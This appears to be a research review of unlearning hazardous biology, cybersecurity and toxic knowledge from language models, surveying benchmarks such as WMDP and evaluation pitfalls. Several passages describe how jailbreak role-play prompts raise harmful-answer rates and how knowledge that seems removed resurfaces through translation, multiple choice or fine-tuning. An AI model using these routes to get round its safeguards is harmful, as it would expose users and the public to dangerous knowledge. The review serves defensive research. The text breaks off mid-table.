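# Removing harmful knowledge from large language models by unlearning: targeted and broad approaches

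## What unlearning is and what it is meant to remove

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour, without training a replacement from scratch. Computer scientists first worked on it so that people could have their personal data taken out of learning systems. Since about 2023 researchers have also tried it on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to make them safer. Such a model may hold facts and skills that would help someone make a pathogen or attack a computer network, and it may produce abusive or dangerous text on request. The training data come from an enormous crawl of the web, and Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, consider it unrealistic to remove all such material beforehand. Unlearning tries to remove it afterwards, at a small fraction of the cost of retraining.

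### How a fact sits in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage of T tokens is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

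The vertical bar means "given". After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". At this level of description, that is roughly what it means for the model to know the fact.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to turn input tokens into probabilities. The fairly small models common in unlearning experiments have between one and seven billion weights. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, shifts all the weights slightly, and repeats this over the whole corpus. Fine-tuning is the same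 procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset, starting from the weights of a trained model. Most unlearning methods for language models are some form of fine-tuning, with a loss designed to remove something the model has learned.

Each training text slightly changes a great many weights, which many other texts also change, so training does not assign a fact to a specific location. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, an early survey, describe the resulting knowledge as distributed over high-dimensional vectors. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, conclude that nobody can cleanly find and delete one piece of information in the weights the way one deletes a row in a database. Some researchers still try to locate specific information. One method in the survey searches for the neurons most closely tied to private details,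 such as names and ID numbers, and sets their activation to zero, but it assumes that such neurons exist.

### The standard set-up and its missing reference

An unlearning experiment starts with two collections of text. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. In the textbook version, which Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, the forget set is part of the original training data and the retain set is the rest. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write p* for the output distribution of this retrained model and p_u for that of the unlearned one. The task is to make the distance D(p_u, p*) as small as the chosen method allows. The unlearned model should therefore disclose as little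 as possible of the forget data. It should also answer everything else as well as before, which the field calls preserving utility.

Si and colleagues define the requirements without comparing against a retrained model. The unlearned model's outputs should be far from the original model's on the forget set and close to them on the retain set. This criterion is easier to compute but weaker, because a model that answers every forget-set question with gibberish meets the first requirement, even though it is nothing like a model that never saw the data.

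Experiments on harmful knowledge also differ from the textbook version in that the forget and retain sets are samples, not a division of the model's training data. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the forget set consists of papers and documents that come with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The retain set is Wikitext, a corpus of general text. The first set represents dangerous biology and cybersecurity, and the second represents everything worth keeping. The experimenters ran their method on two existing models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. Many studies add a neighbour set, text that resembles the forget set but is not a target, such as ordinary biology, because damage tends to appear there first. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, consider making the model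 forget generally easier than sparing the neighbours and general knowledge.

Comparison with a model retrained without the harmful data would settle most arguments about whether unlearning had worked, but such a model is almost never available. Retraining is expensive, and outside auditors usually have no access to the training data. Even a developer with the data and the money would have to find every relevant passage in a web-scale corpus. Some hazardous knowledge is clearly delimited, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, an example given by Bogen and colleagues. But most of it can be derived from material that is harmless on its own. As they point out, a high-school chemistry curriculum is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and few people would want a model that didn't know high-school chemistry.

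So even retraining without the targeted data, which the literature often calls the "gold standard", can fail to remove the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. It still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included photographs of him at Disney World. A language model retrained without certain virology papers might likewise reconstruct much of their content from the remaining data.

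Researchers have built a small-scale substitute for a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. In a benchmark called TOFU, they fine-tune a model on facts about invented authors, choose some of those authors as the forget set, and fine-tune the base model again without them to get a reference model. Yuan and colleagues examined how this reference model answers questions about the authors it was not trained on. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed its answers to 74% of the forget-set questions as hallucinations. A model that perfectly imitated the retrained one would therefore often invent confident falsehoods about what it had forgotten. That may or may not be harmless when the question is about pathogens, but few developers would choose it as the goal.

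### From deletion requests to dangerous capabilities

The term "machine unlearning" comes from *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), by Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University. They meant it for removing people's data and everything derived from it when they want it gone, purging samples that an attacker had planted in a malware detector's training data, and removing wrong entries from a recommendation engine. Their technique was to rewrite a learning algorithm so that it depended on the training data only through a small number of sums. To forget a sample, one subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day. The technique does not carry over to large neural networks, because their dependence on the training data cannot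 be reduced to a few sums.

Much of the early demand for unlearning came from European law. By October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links from its results under the "right to be forgotten" ruling of the European Union's highest court, and since 2018 Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation has given individuals a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues describe this reading as still under debate. Work in this tradition split into exact unlearning, which must produce the same model as retraining without the data, and approximate unlearning, which need only come close. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) rules out both for language models because of the computation required and the volume of data. It credits Yao and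 colleagues with the first unlearning set-up made for such models, in 2023. Their goal was to make the model output blank space in response to harmful prompts, which had little to do with erasing personal data.

That changed the purpose of unlearning. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) defines the task as eliminating the influence of "unlearning targets" and removing the associated model capabilities. By May 2024, an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bogen and colleagues quote, recommended unlearning to help counter capabilities useful for explosives, bioweapons and cyberattacks.

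A capability is much harder to specify for deletion than a record. Someone who asks for erasure names the data, and the request may be satisfied even if the model can still guess the same facts from other people's data, provided those people consented. In safety, unlearning fails if the model can still work out the dangerous step from what remains, even when the document describing that step has been removed. Qiu and colleagues note that researchers usually turn abstract targets back into samples by collecting texts about the capability and unlearning those. The result then depends heavily on how well the texts represent the capability.

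### Knowledge, expression and refusal

Harmful knowledge is facts and skills that could help someone cause serious harm. Harmful expression is output that is harmful as text, such as toxic language or a compliant answer to a dangerous request. A model can have either without the other. For example, it could write racist abuse while knowing no virology, or know virology well and discuss it politely with medical students. Preventing harmful expression only requires keeping the text from appearing, but removing harmful knowledge also requires guarding against people who try to extract it by other means.

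Developers mostly deal with both by training the model to refuse. In one common technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), they assemble pairs of answers to the same request and train the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The model learns to respond to a dangerous question with an apology. The harmful answer may well still be in the weights, so whether the model refuses depends largely on whether the request looks like the ones in training. A jailbreak prompt exploits this by adding wording to a harmful request to get round the safety training, for example a role-play in which the rules supposedly do not apply. Sasaki and colleagues put two sets of plain harmful questions to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had already had such training, and a judge model counted harmful answers to 7.0% of one set and 8.8% of the other. When they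 combined the questions with 20 types of jailbreak prompt, the figures rose to 52.5% and 51.1%. The increases were smaller for the three-billion-parameter version, from 2.0% to 18.1% and from 4.6% to 10.2%, but harmful answers became more frequent in all four models they tried.

Unlearning aims to leave the model with no harmful knowledge to disclose if refusal fails. Si and colleagues also observe that training on human preferences requires examples of good answers, which are expensive to collect, while unlearning can use only examples of what should be removed. In practice, unlearning and refusal training overlap. Several methods called unlearning fine-tune the model to answer "I don't know" to questions in the forget set, which is the same technique as refusal training applied to a narrower subject.

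### Suppression and removal

Removal takes knowledge out of a model's weights, while suppression stops it from appearing in outputs but may leave the weights able to produce it. Nearly everyone in the field accepts this distinction, but they classify methods differently. Ren and colleagues classify them by intention. They call training that reverses the usual loss on the forget set removal-intended and refusal fine-tuning suppression-intended, but concede that many removal-intended methods may only suppress. Bogen and colleagues count as removal only retraining without the data, or a procedure that provably matches or approximates such retraining. They consider most unlearning of generative models to be suppression, closer to alignment (making models behave as people want) than to deletion. Their stricter standard is safer for judging claims of removal, because a developer's intention is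 not evidence about the weights, and later tests have often found supposedly forgotten knowledge still there.

Whether suppression is enough depends on who has the model's weights. Ren and colleagues think it may suffice for filtering harmful knowledge, which is a reasonable position for a model behind a company's interface with filters on its inputs and outputs. But when a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filters and train it further. Even if the knowledge is removed, a user can paste the missing information into the prompt, and a model that reasons well can then work with it much as if it had never lost it.

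### List the harm, generalise from it, or list what may stay

Removing harm from a model requires specifying it in some way. The direct way is to list what must be removed, as the WMDP documents do for biology and cybersecurity. Another is to collect representative examples of harm and train the model so that the effect extends to requests outside the collection. To this end, one method in the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues adds random noise before and after each harmful example. In their own method, Sasaki and colleagues specify only what to retain, such as medical knowledge and the ability to follow medical instructions, and make the model forget everything else.

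The targeted approach works from a list of what to remove. Generalising from examples and specifying only what the model may keep are both broad approaches, because they are meant to cover harm that nobody listed. A list can be checked, but it doesn't cover anything left off it. Sasaki and colleagues, who argue for a rival method, judge generalising from examples still inadequate against jailbreak prompts. Their own method removes harmless abilities along with dangerous ones, so they consider it better suited to a medical or teaching assistant than to a general-purpose chatbot.

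Even a list requires some generalisation. *Explainable LLM Unlearning through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the scope of a text, for a given task, as all texts that carry the same unit of knowledge, including paraphrases and translations. Removing the text means removing everything in its scope. The paper tests a model after unlearning with negative preference optimisation, a widely used method. The model responded to a biology question in English with meaningless repeated characters, but revealed the knowledge when asked in Spanish.

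Part of the literature uses "targeted" to describe something other than what is removed. Yuan and colleagues call unlearning targeted when the developer specifies how the model should answer a forgotten question, such as "Sorry, I don't know", and untargeted when the model must only stop giving the old answer. Liao and colleagues require both a specified scope and a specified response. A method that lowers the probability of a fixed list of virology papers is targeted if the word refers to what is removed, but untargeted by Yuan and colleagues' definition. If a paper reports that targeted unlearning did better than untargeted, the comparison may therefore be about how the model declines to answer, and not about whether a list works better than a broad approach.

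## Choosing what to remove and building the forget set

To make a model unlearn a subject such as hazardous biology, a developer must first decide which knowledge counts as hazardous and then find or write documents that contain it. Researchers have tried several sources for these documents, and the choice affects how much of the hazardous knowledge the model forgets and how much other knowledge it loses.

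### Documents chosen by experts

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, began with threat models, which describe how an attacker would proceed and where a language model could help. For biology, the attacker thinks of a threat, obtains its design (a DNA sequence, for example), builds it, tests it and improves it. Li and colleagues then sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general biology, which should stay in the model. The highest includes knowledge such as a recipe for smallpox, which nobody can put in a public dataset without helping attackers. The middle level is expert virology, such as the protocols for reconstructing viruses. They target this middle level, on the theory that a model without it will also be less able to help with a weapon.

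According to *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the WMDP team built its forget set by choosing subfields and categories of knowledge that matched the threat model, identifying good databases and filtering them for relevant documents. Li and colleagues report that unlearning with this material lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions and mostly preserved general ability. The work is slow and has to be repeated for each new subject. Li and colleagues put the cost of developing the test questions at over $200,000. Zhu and colleagues cite that paper when they say that building a forget set may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the documents alone may have cost much less. The documents also don't serve every field in WMDP equally. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) counts 408 chemistry questions among the 3,668, but the unlearning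 experiments in that paper and in Zhu and colleagues' cover only biology and cybersecurity.

A less carefully collected forget set can badly damage a model's other abilities. Zhu and colleagues tested CTFTime, a cybersecurity forget set that another team had scraped from relevant sources and filtered by simple criteria such as length or keywords. They applied it to Mistral-7B, a small open model, using RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget texts. The model's score on grade-school maths problems fell from 50.2% to 4.5%, but only to 48.2% when they used RMU with the expert-selected WMDP documents. Expert selection doesn't always prevent the damage, though. When they used the WMDP cybersecurity documents with a different method, representation rerouting, the maths score fell to 3.7%.

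### Textbooks written by a language model

Zhu and colleagues designed a pipeline that builds a forget set without experts, given only the name of a subject. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap commercial model, first proposes 10 subfields. For each subfield, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, or 800 in total. It then writes five short textbook chapters per bullet point. The pipeline splits the resulting 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

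They compared this with the WMDP documents and with two cheaper alternatives. One was a list of key facts that GPT-4o-mini wrote when given just a keyword, and the other was a selection of relevant passages that it picked out of large web corpora. They ran every forget set on two models with three unlearning methods and scored each result by

U = −0.5 × S_f + 0.5 × S_r

where S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on the target questions and S_r the average percentage change on tests of general ability. With RMU, for example, the WMDP biology documents took Mistral-7B from 67.5% to 30.9% on the target questions, a change of −54.2%, and changed its general scores by −5.2%, so U was 24.5. Averaging the published scores over the six combinations of model and method gives:

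| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP documents | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Synthetic textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Passages filtered from web corpora | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Facts from a keyword | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| CTFTime | – | 4.3 |

Zhu and colleagues call the textbook comparable to the expert set, which is fair for cybersecurity. The expert average there is lowered by the one collapse described above and would otherwise be slightly higher than the textbook's. For biology, the comparison overstates how well the textbook did. The expert documents did better in five of the six combinations, so a developer worried about pathogens would still have reason to pay for experts. With RMU on Llama3-8B, the expert documents reduced accuracy from 71.0% to 27.8%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, while the textbook reduced it only to 49.2%.

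The textbook's advantage over the cheaper sets seems to come partly from its variety. When Zhu and colleagues removed the subfields, audience levels and bullet points from the pipeline, the chapters became more repetitive and the average biology score fell from 17.8 to 14.2, though the cybersecurity score hardly changed. In their tests on the Harry Potter novels, a synthetic textbook about the novels usually worked better as a forget set than excerpts from them.

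### Data from the model that must forget

A textbook written by GPT-4o-mini reflects that model's knowledge, which may differ in content or form from the target model's. The same problem arises with harmful expression, where the forget set usually consists of dangerous requests paired with compliant answers. PKU-SafeRLHF is a public dataset of such pairs, with labels showing which answers are unsafe. Someone has to collect and judge the answers, and they may not resemble anything the target model would write.

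Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, have the target model write its own forget data. For toxic language, they took the opening lines from two existing datasets, discarded the recorded continuations and had Llama3-8B write new ones. A search algorithm tested instructions to put before the openings, rating each by how toxic the outputs were and how much they differed from one another and from the data already collected. The first of the winning instructions simply asked for a toxic and insulting response. Three rounds produced 89,497 samples.

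To test whether the source of the data mattered, they fine-tuned a small add-on module on each forget set and subtracted it from the model's weights, adjusting the strength until the toxicity scores were about equal. They measured the damage by perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting it. Perplexity rose from 7.2 in the original model to 10.4 after unlearning with the external data, but only to 7.8 with data the model generated itself. In a second task, making the model stop recognising people's names, the self-generated data again did less damage, but recognition of places, dates and other categories meant to be retained still fell by well over a third.

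This is good evidence that self-generated data are gentler, at least for toxicity. The method needs a program that can score how well an output represents the target, and such programs exist for toxic language. One for dangerous virology is harder to imagine, and Xie and colleagues did not try that subject. Zhu and colleagues come closer to it with biology textbooks written by models. Mistral-7B's own textbook worked about as well for unlearning as GPT-4o-mini's, but Llama3-8B did worse with its own. In both studies somebody still chooses a subject, whereas the method by Sasaki and colleagues unlearns text that the model generates without being restricted to one.

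Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, give the model's own data a stricter structure. A knowledge triplet consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts). They define a concept as all the triplets in which a given person or thing appears, and they consider the concept forgotten when the model can supply neither the name from a description nor the attributes from the name. The procedure has these steps:

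1. Ask the model to describe the target in triplets, and have a copy of the original model check each one.
2. Turn each valid triplet into a sentence and lower the probability of the attribute, given the name.
3. Lower the probability of some longer descriptions of the target, which the original model wrote at the start.
4. Ask for triplets again and repeat, so that later rounds pick up facts the model can still produce.

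Yamashita and colleagues tried this on 30 real people, counting only facts the model had known beforehand. Mistral-7B forgot the targets completely but could still name 69.8% of the other people in the test from descriptions and supply 84.0% of their attributes. Unlearning from Wikipedia text about the targets also made the model forget them completely, but it could then name only 9.3% of the other people and supply 12.4% of their attributes. The triplets contained only 38.0% of the facts the model knew about the targets. When the researchers gave the model a list of relation types to fill in, coverage rose to 88.0% and unlearning did even less damage to other knowledge.

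So an incomplete list can be enough to make a model forget a person. It probably helps that every fact about a person is tied to one name. But dangerous knowledge is often procedural, and Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge, such as instructions for making a bomb, for future work.

### One fact in several forms

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Jane Austen wrote *Emma*, and the forget set contains the question "Who wrote *Emma*?" with its answer. A user can get the same fact in other ways, and a list of question-answer pairs covers those ways very unevenly.

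In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured this with ORT, a test of facts about 200 famous people in several formats. Among other methods, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B to refuse questions about those people and compared the probability of the right answer before and after. The last column below gives their average results for each form, with the *Emma* fact as an illustration.

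| Form | Example | Right answer | Fall in its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Who wrote *Emma*? | Jane Austen | 58% |
| Statement with a gap | The author of *Emma* is ___. | Jane Austen | 34% |
| Multiple choice | Who wrote *Emma*? A. George Eliot; B. Jane Austen; C. Mary Shelley; D. Charlotte Brontë | B | 6% |
| Two-step inference | In which county did the author of *Emma* grow up? | Hampshire | not in the test |

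The list covers the question and, to some extent, the statement. It barely covers the multiple-choice item, because training on "Who wrote *Emma*?" doesn't teach the model to avoid the letter B. The two-step question is in principle even harder to cover, because its answer is not in the forget set and the model needs the forgotten fact only as an intermediate step that it never has to write down. The developer could add this question to the list, but there are too many others like it to list, and training the model not to say "Hampshire" would damage knowledge that nobody wanted to remove.

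Ye and colleagues also tested gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse so that the forget text becomes less probable. They applied it to plain prose about the same people, without questions. The falls were more even across questions (42%) and statements (49%), but multiple choice fell by only 20%, and answers the model had to spell one character at a time fell by 15%. Spelling uses different tokens from those in the forget text, so the training seems to have mostly suppressed particular tokens and left much of the association behind. Negative preference optimisation showed the same pattern on this model. With the same method on Mistral-7B, spelled-out answers fell by 80%, but answers about people the model was supposed to remember also fell by 72%, so this was mostly general damage.

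The dependence on form also causes the model to forget too much. The refusal training barely affected multiple choice, but it made correct answers to plain questions about other people 48% less probable, because the model had partly learned to refuse such questions about anyone.

These were plain questions from a user with no access to the weights and no jailbreak prompts, so a determined attacker would presumably do better. Ye and colleagues propose a method that redirects the model's internal representation of the person to somebody else. It outperformed the other methods on Llama3-8B, but still reduced the probability of correct multiple-choice answers by only a quarter, from 71% to 54%. It is sensible to include more forms of each fact in the forget set, but no set can cover all of them.

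### Facts that belong on both lists

Most unlearning methods minimise the sum of two losses, one that worsens the model's performance on the forget set and one that maintains it on the retain set. This works well if the two sets have nothing in common, but if a fact belongs in both, the losses push the weights in opposite directions and the result depends on which loss is stronger.

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned bioweapons being asked whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a potential weapon, so it's unclear how a good unlearned model should respond. Standard benchmarks don't include such cases, because their forget and retain questions are very different from each other. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes unlearning methods look better than they are.

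Their simplest test joins a forget question and a retain question into one prompt. They score the reply by how much of the original model's answer to the retain question reappears in it, in the same order. For a version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned the WMDP documents by gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on retain data, the score was 0.29 when the retain question came alone and 0.08 when it came with a forget question. In one case, the model answered a retain question about Euler's theorem in number theory recognisably, though with nonsense symbols scattered through the answer, but when a question about cloning norovirus came first, the reply contained nothing about the theorem.

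The size of these drops is open to doubt. Hu and colleagues don't report how much the original model's score falls when it has to answer two questions at once, and some fall is likely in a short reply. They also concede that counting shared words is a crude measure. Another of their tests avoids both problems. In multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they replaced only wrong options with terms from the forget documents, so a question on abstract algebra might include the name of a viral enzyme among its options. Accuracy after RMU fell from 61% to 50%, while gradient ascent and the other methods changed by two points or less. So whether overlap does harm depends on the method as well as the data.

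Facts to forget and facts to keep can also overlap within the texts a model learned from. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about invented people, then tried to remove some. When the training texts had presented each fact separately, the models lost the targeted facts faster than the rest. When the texts were biographical paragraphs that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, the models in most cases lost both at nearly the same rate, which makes unlearning almost useless. Removing everything in a paragraph worked better, as did removing single facts when each had its own sentence.

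Facts that appeared in the training data in three paraphrases were harder to remove than facts that appeared in one, although paraphrasing the whole training corpus made unlearning more effective overall. Wu and colleagues got all these results by fine-tuning on synthetic data and did not test knowledge from pretraining. If these results carry over, hazardous biology would be hard to unlearn, because dangerous and ordinary details appear in the same paragraphs of virology papers.

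People have to make some of these decisions before training starts. Li and colleagues classed the engineering of viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells, as hazardous. Gene therapy depends on it, but they reasoned that the public gains little from wide access to this knowledge. In cybersecurity they favoured removing knowledge that is mainly offensive, but they acknowledge that unlearning may hurt defenders as much as attackers. To address this, they propose giving the public the unlearned model and approved professionals the original.

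When Zhu and colleagues used the synthetic cybersecurity textbook with representation rerouting, Mistral-7B lost only 1.9% on average across the general tests, which would normally count as a success. But its accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions, which cover ordinary course material, fell from 66.0% to 33.7%. An average over many subjects can easily hide this kind of loss.

### Harm that nobody listed

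Li and colleagues write that an open benchmark cannot list every area of dual-use biology, and they deliberately left out further material on how an attacker might release a pandemic pathogen. Anyone who publishes a forget set has the same problem, because a complete collection of dangerous texts would itself be dangerous. Developers who use a public set must therefore remove nearby knowledge and hope that the effect extends to what the set omits. A developer can keep a fuller set private, but then outsiders can't check what it covers.

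Other omissions happen because nobody foresaw the harm. New software vulnerabilities and kinds of fraud appear after a developer has compiled the list, and Xie and colleagues note that forget data may go out of date as models acquire new knowledge. No list can cover all harmful expression, because people can make dangerous requests about almost any subject, in any wording. Synthetic textbooks make it much quicker to add a subject, since generating them requires only its name, but someone must still think of the subject.

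## Setting the tests of success before training

An unlearned model should lack the hazardous knowledge, not produce harmful text on request, and do everything else as well as before. Each of these needs its own tests, and there are many to choose from. A survey by Qiu and colleagues compares 18 benchmarks and sorts the ways of measuring what a model has memorised into ten categories. A developer who chooses tests after training can usually find one that makes the result look good, so developers should set the questions, scoring and pass marks before running any method.

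Tuning causes a less obvious version of the same problem. Most methods have several settings, such as the weight of the forget loss, and developers try many combinations and keep the best. Suppose 20 combinations all leave a model with a true accuracy of 27%, and each is tested on about 2,000 questions. Each measured score would typically be off by about one point, and if the errors were independent, the lowest of the 20 would on average be near 25%. The developer would report a better result than any of the combinations had achieved. Developers can avoid this by tuning on some of the questions and reporting the score on the rest.

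### What the WMDP questions measure

Of the 3,668 WMDP questions, 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them based on threat models, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. Over 60% concern finding vulnerabilities and building tools to exploit them, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest stage and the one where language models may help most.

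They could not publish truly dangerous questions, so they wrote questions about knowledge close to it. Some cover precursors to dangerous knowledge. For example, research on making known pathogens more transmissible comes before developing new ones, so a model that has lost knowledge of how to do the earlier work should also have lost much of what it knew about the later work. In chemistry, they wrote questions near the boundary of what they considered sensitive. For cyberweapons, they asked about separate components, such as the trigger or the means of infection, and preferred components with mainly offensive uses.

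Experts then flagged questions they thought too sensitive, and the team removed them. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped assess the set against US export controls. The team kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B's accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, both before and after the team unlearned hazardous biology from it. This is some evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge, though 122 questions is a small sample.

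To score a model, a program shows it a question with four options and takes as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the next token. A model that knows nothing relevant will score about 25%, the chance score, and so will a model that always picks A, if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k) × 25%, so a score of 31% corresponds to knowing about 8% of the answers. This conversion is rough because a model may know enough to rule out one option without knowing the answer.

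A model can get the chance score of 25% without writing anything. One so badly damaged that it produces only gibberish will score about as well as one that has lost only the targeted knowledge, and only utility tests can distinguish the two. A score far below 25% would suggest that the knowledge remains, because a model can consistently avoid the right answers only if it can still identify them.

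Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use. They don't conclude that a model with a high score is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. When they released the benchmark in March 2024, Time reported that GPT-4 scored 82% on the biology questions, although research at the time suggested that the model helped would-be bioterrorists no more than internet access did.

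A low score also supports only limited conclusions. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may answer them from memory without understanding the subject. Unlearning might then remove the memorised facts but leave the understanding. The questions also stay fixed while threats change, and can miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks. Li and colleagues themselves warn that relying on WMDP alone may give a false sense of safety. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, told Time that testing whether a model readily answers questions is easy but may not show whether the information has gone from the model.

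A model might also lose the ability to pick the right letter on a multiple-choice question but still be able to explain the answer in its own words. Ye and colleagues found the opposite: refusal training affected plain questions far more than multiple-choice ones. It therefore makes sense to test the same facts in both forms.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers may have used different versions of the questions. The first release had 4,157 questions. Yi-34B-Chat, without unlearning, scored 46% on the cybersecurity questions according to Time's report on that release, but 49.7% in the later version of the paper.

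### How much of a score is luck

Treat the questions as a random sample from all the questions the experts might have written. For a model with true accuracy p and a test of n questions, the standard error of the score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For pure guessing on the cybersecurity questions, this is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,987), or 0.0097. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points. A guessing model should therefore score between about 23% and 27%. The margins for smaller sets are wider:

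| Question set | Number of questions | 95% margin around 25% |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 1,987 | ±1.9 points |
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | ±2.4 points |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | ±4.2 points |
| Private biology questions | 122 | ±7.7 points |
| Reconnaissance questions within WMDP cybersecurity | 20 | ±19 points |

Li and colleagues call Zephyr-7B's accuracy after unlearning nearly random. Its cybersecurity score was 28.2%, close to chance but outside the margin, so the model probably kept a little of the knowledge. The 20 reconnaissance questions are too few to show anything by themselves.

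The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Questions written from the same paper or about the same kind of code are not, so the real margin is somewhat wider. But comparing one model before and after unlearning on the same questions can be more precise than two separate scores, because question difficulty affects both. Adding more questions does not correct for a test that covers the wrong things.

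### The same fact by another route

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested whether models that forget a training example also forget what is logically tied to it, which they call implicit knowledge. Their benchmark, UGBench, contains several variants of the questions in the forget set. If that set contains the question "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", with the answer Prince William, the variants look like this:

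| Variant | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrased | Which person is Prince Charles's son? |
| Subject replaced | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? |
| Relation reversed | Who is the father of Prince William? |
| One-hop reasoning | When is Prince Charles's son's birthday? |

The rephrased questions are about the invented authors in TOFU and the Harry Potter novels. The other variants come from ZsRE, a dataset that researchers also use to test edits to single facts in a model. Wang and colleagues ran 13 existing unlearning methods on two models, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the methods consistently failed to generalise to the variants. The models could still recall paraphrases of the forgotten answers, and their middle layers still held the target facts.

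Ye and colleagues' test had no one-hop questions like this one, which require a decision about what counts as forgetting. Nobody asked the model to forget Prince William's birthday, so a model that has lost only the family relationship should fail the one-hop question but still give the birthday when the question names William. A test needs both questions to distinguish the loss of that one fact from general damage.

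UGBench scores some answers with ROUGE-L, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. This works poorly for short facts. If the reference is "The author of *Emma* is Jane Austen" and the model replies "The author of *Emma* is George Eliot", five of the seven words match, so the reply scores 0.71 even though it names the wrong author. Wang and colleagues use ROUGE-L for TOFU, and also compare the probability of the correct answer with the probabilities of wrong ones. For the other two datasets, which have shorter answers, they use the F1 score, which combines how much of the reference answer the reply contains with how much of the reply is correct.

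One way to combine forgetting and utility into a single score is to divide the utility score by the average score on the forget set. This ratio becomes very sensitive when forgetting is nearly complete. A model with a utility of 0.30 and a forget score of 0.02 would get 15, while one with a utility of 0.55 and a forget score of 0.04 would get about 14. Most developers would surely prefer the second model, so it is better to set separate pass marks for forgetting and utility.

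Wang and colleagues also propose a method, PERMU, that does not require a list of every variant. It finds the tokens in a question that most affect the answer and adds random noise to the model's representation of them. Adding noise to "Prince Charles", for example, makes words connected to the fact less probable as the answer and words that merely fit the grammar more probable. PERMU then fine-tunes the model so that its predictions shift in the same direction without the noise.

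Wang and colleagues report improvements of up to 50.4% in forgetting the targets and of 40.7% in forgetting implicit knowledge. They designed both the method, PERMU, and the benchmark, UGBench, so an independent test would be more convincing. UGBench contains no hazardous knowledge, though they tested PERMU separately on WMDP.

### Harmful requests and the attack success rate

Harmful expression needs a different test, one that measures what the model writes. The tester sends the model a set of harmful requests, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether each reply is harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of requests whose replies are judged harmful.

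The ASR depends heavily on how the requests relate to the training data. A seen request appears in the forget set. A reworded request asks for the same thing in different words, and an unseen request asks for something the forget set does not contain. The tester can then combine any of them with a jailbreak prompt. For a model trained to stop helping burglars, the test might include:

| Request | Example | What a harmful answer would suggest |
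|---|---|---|
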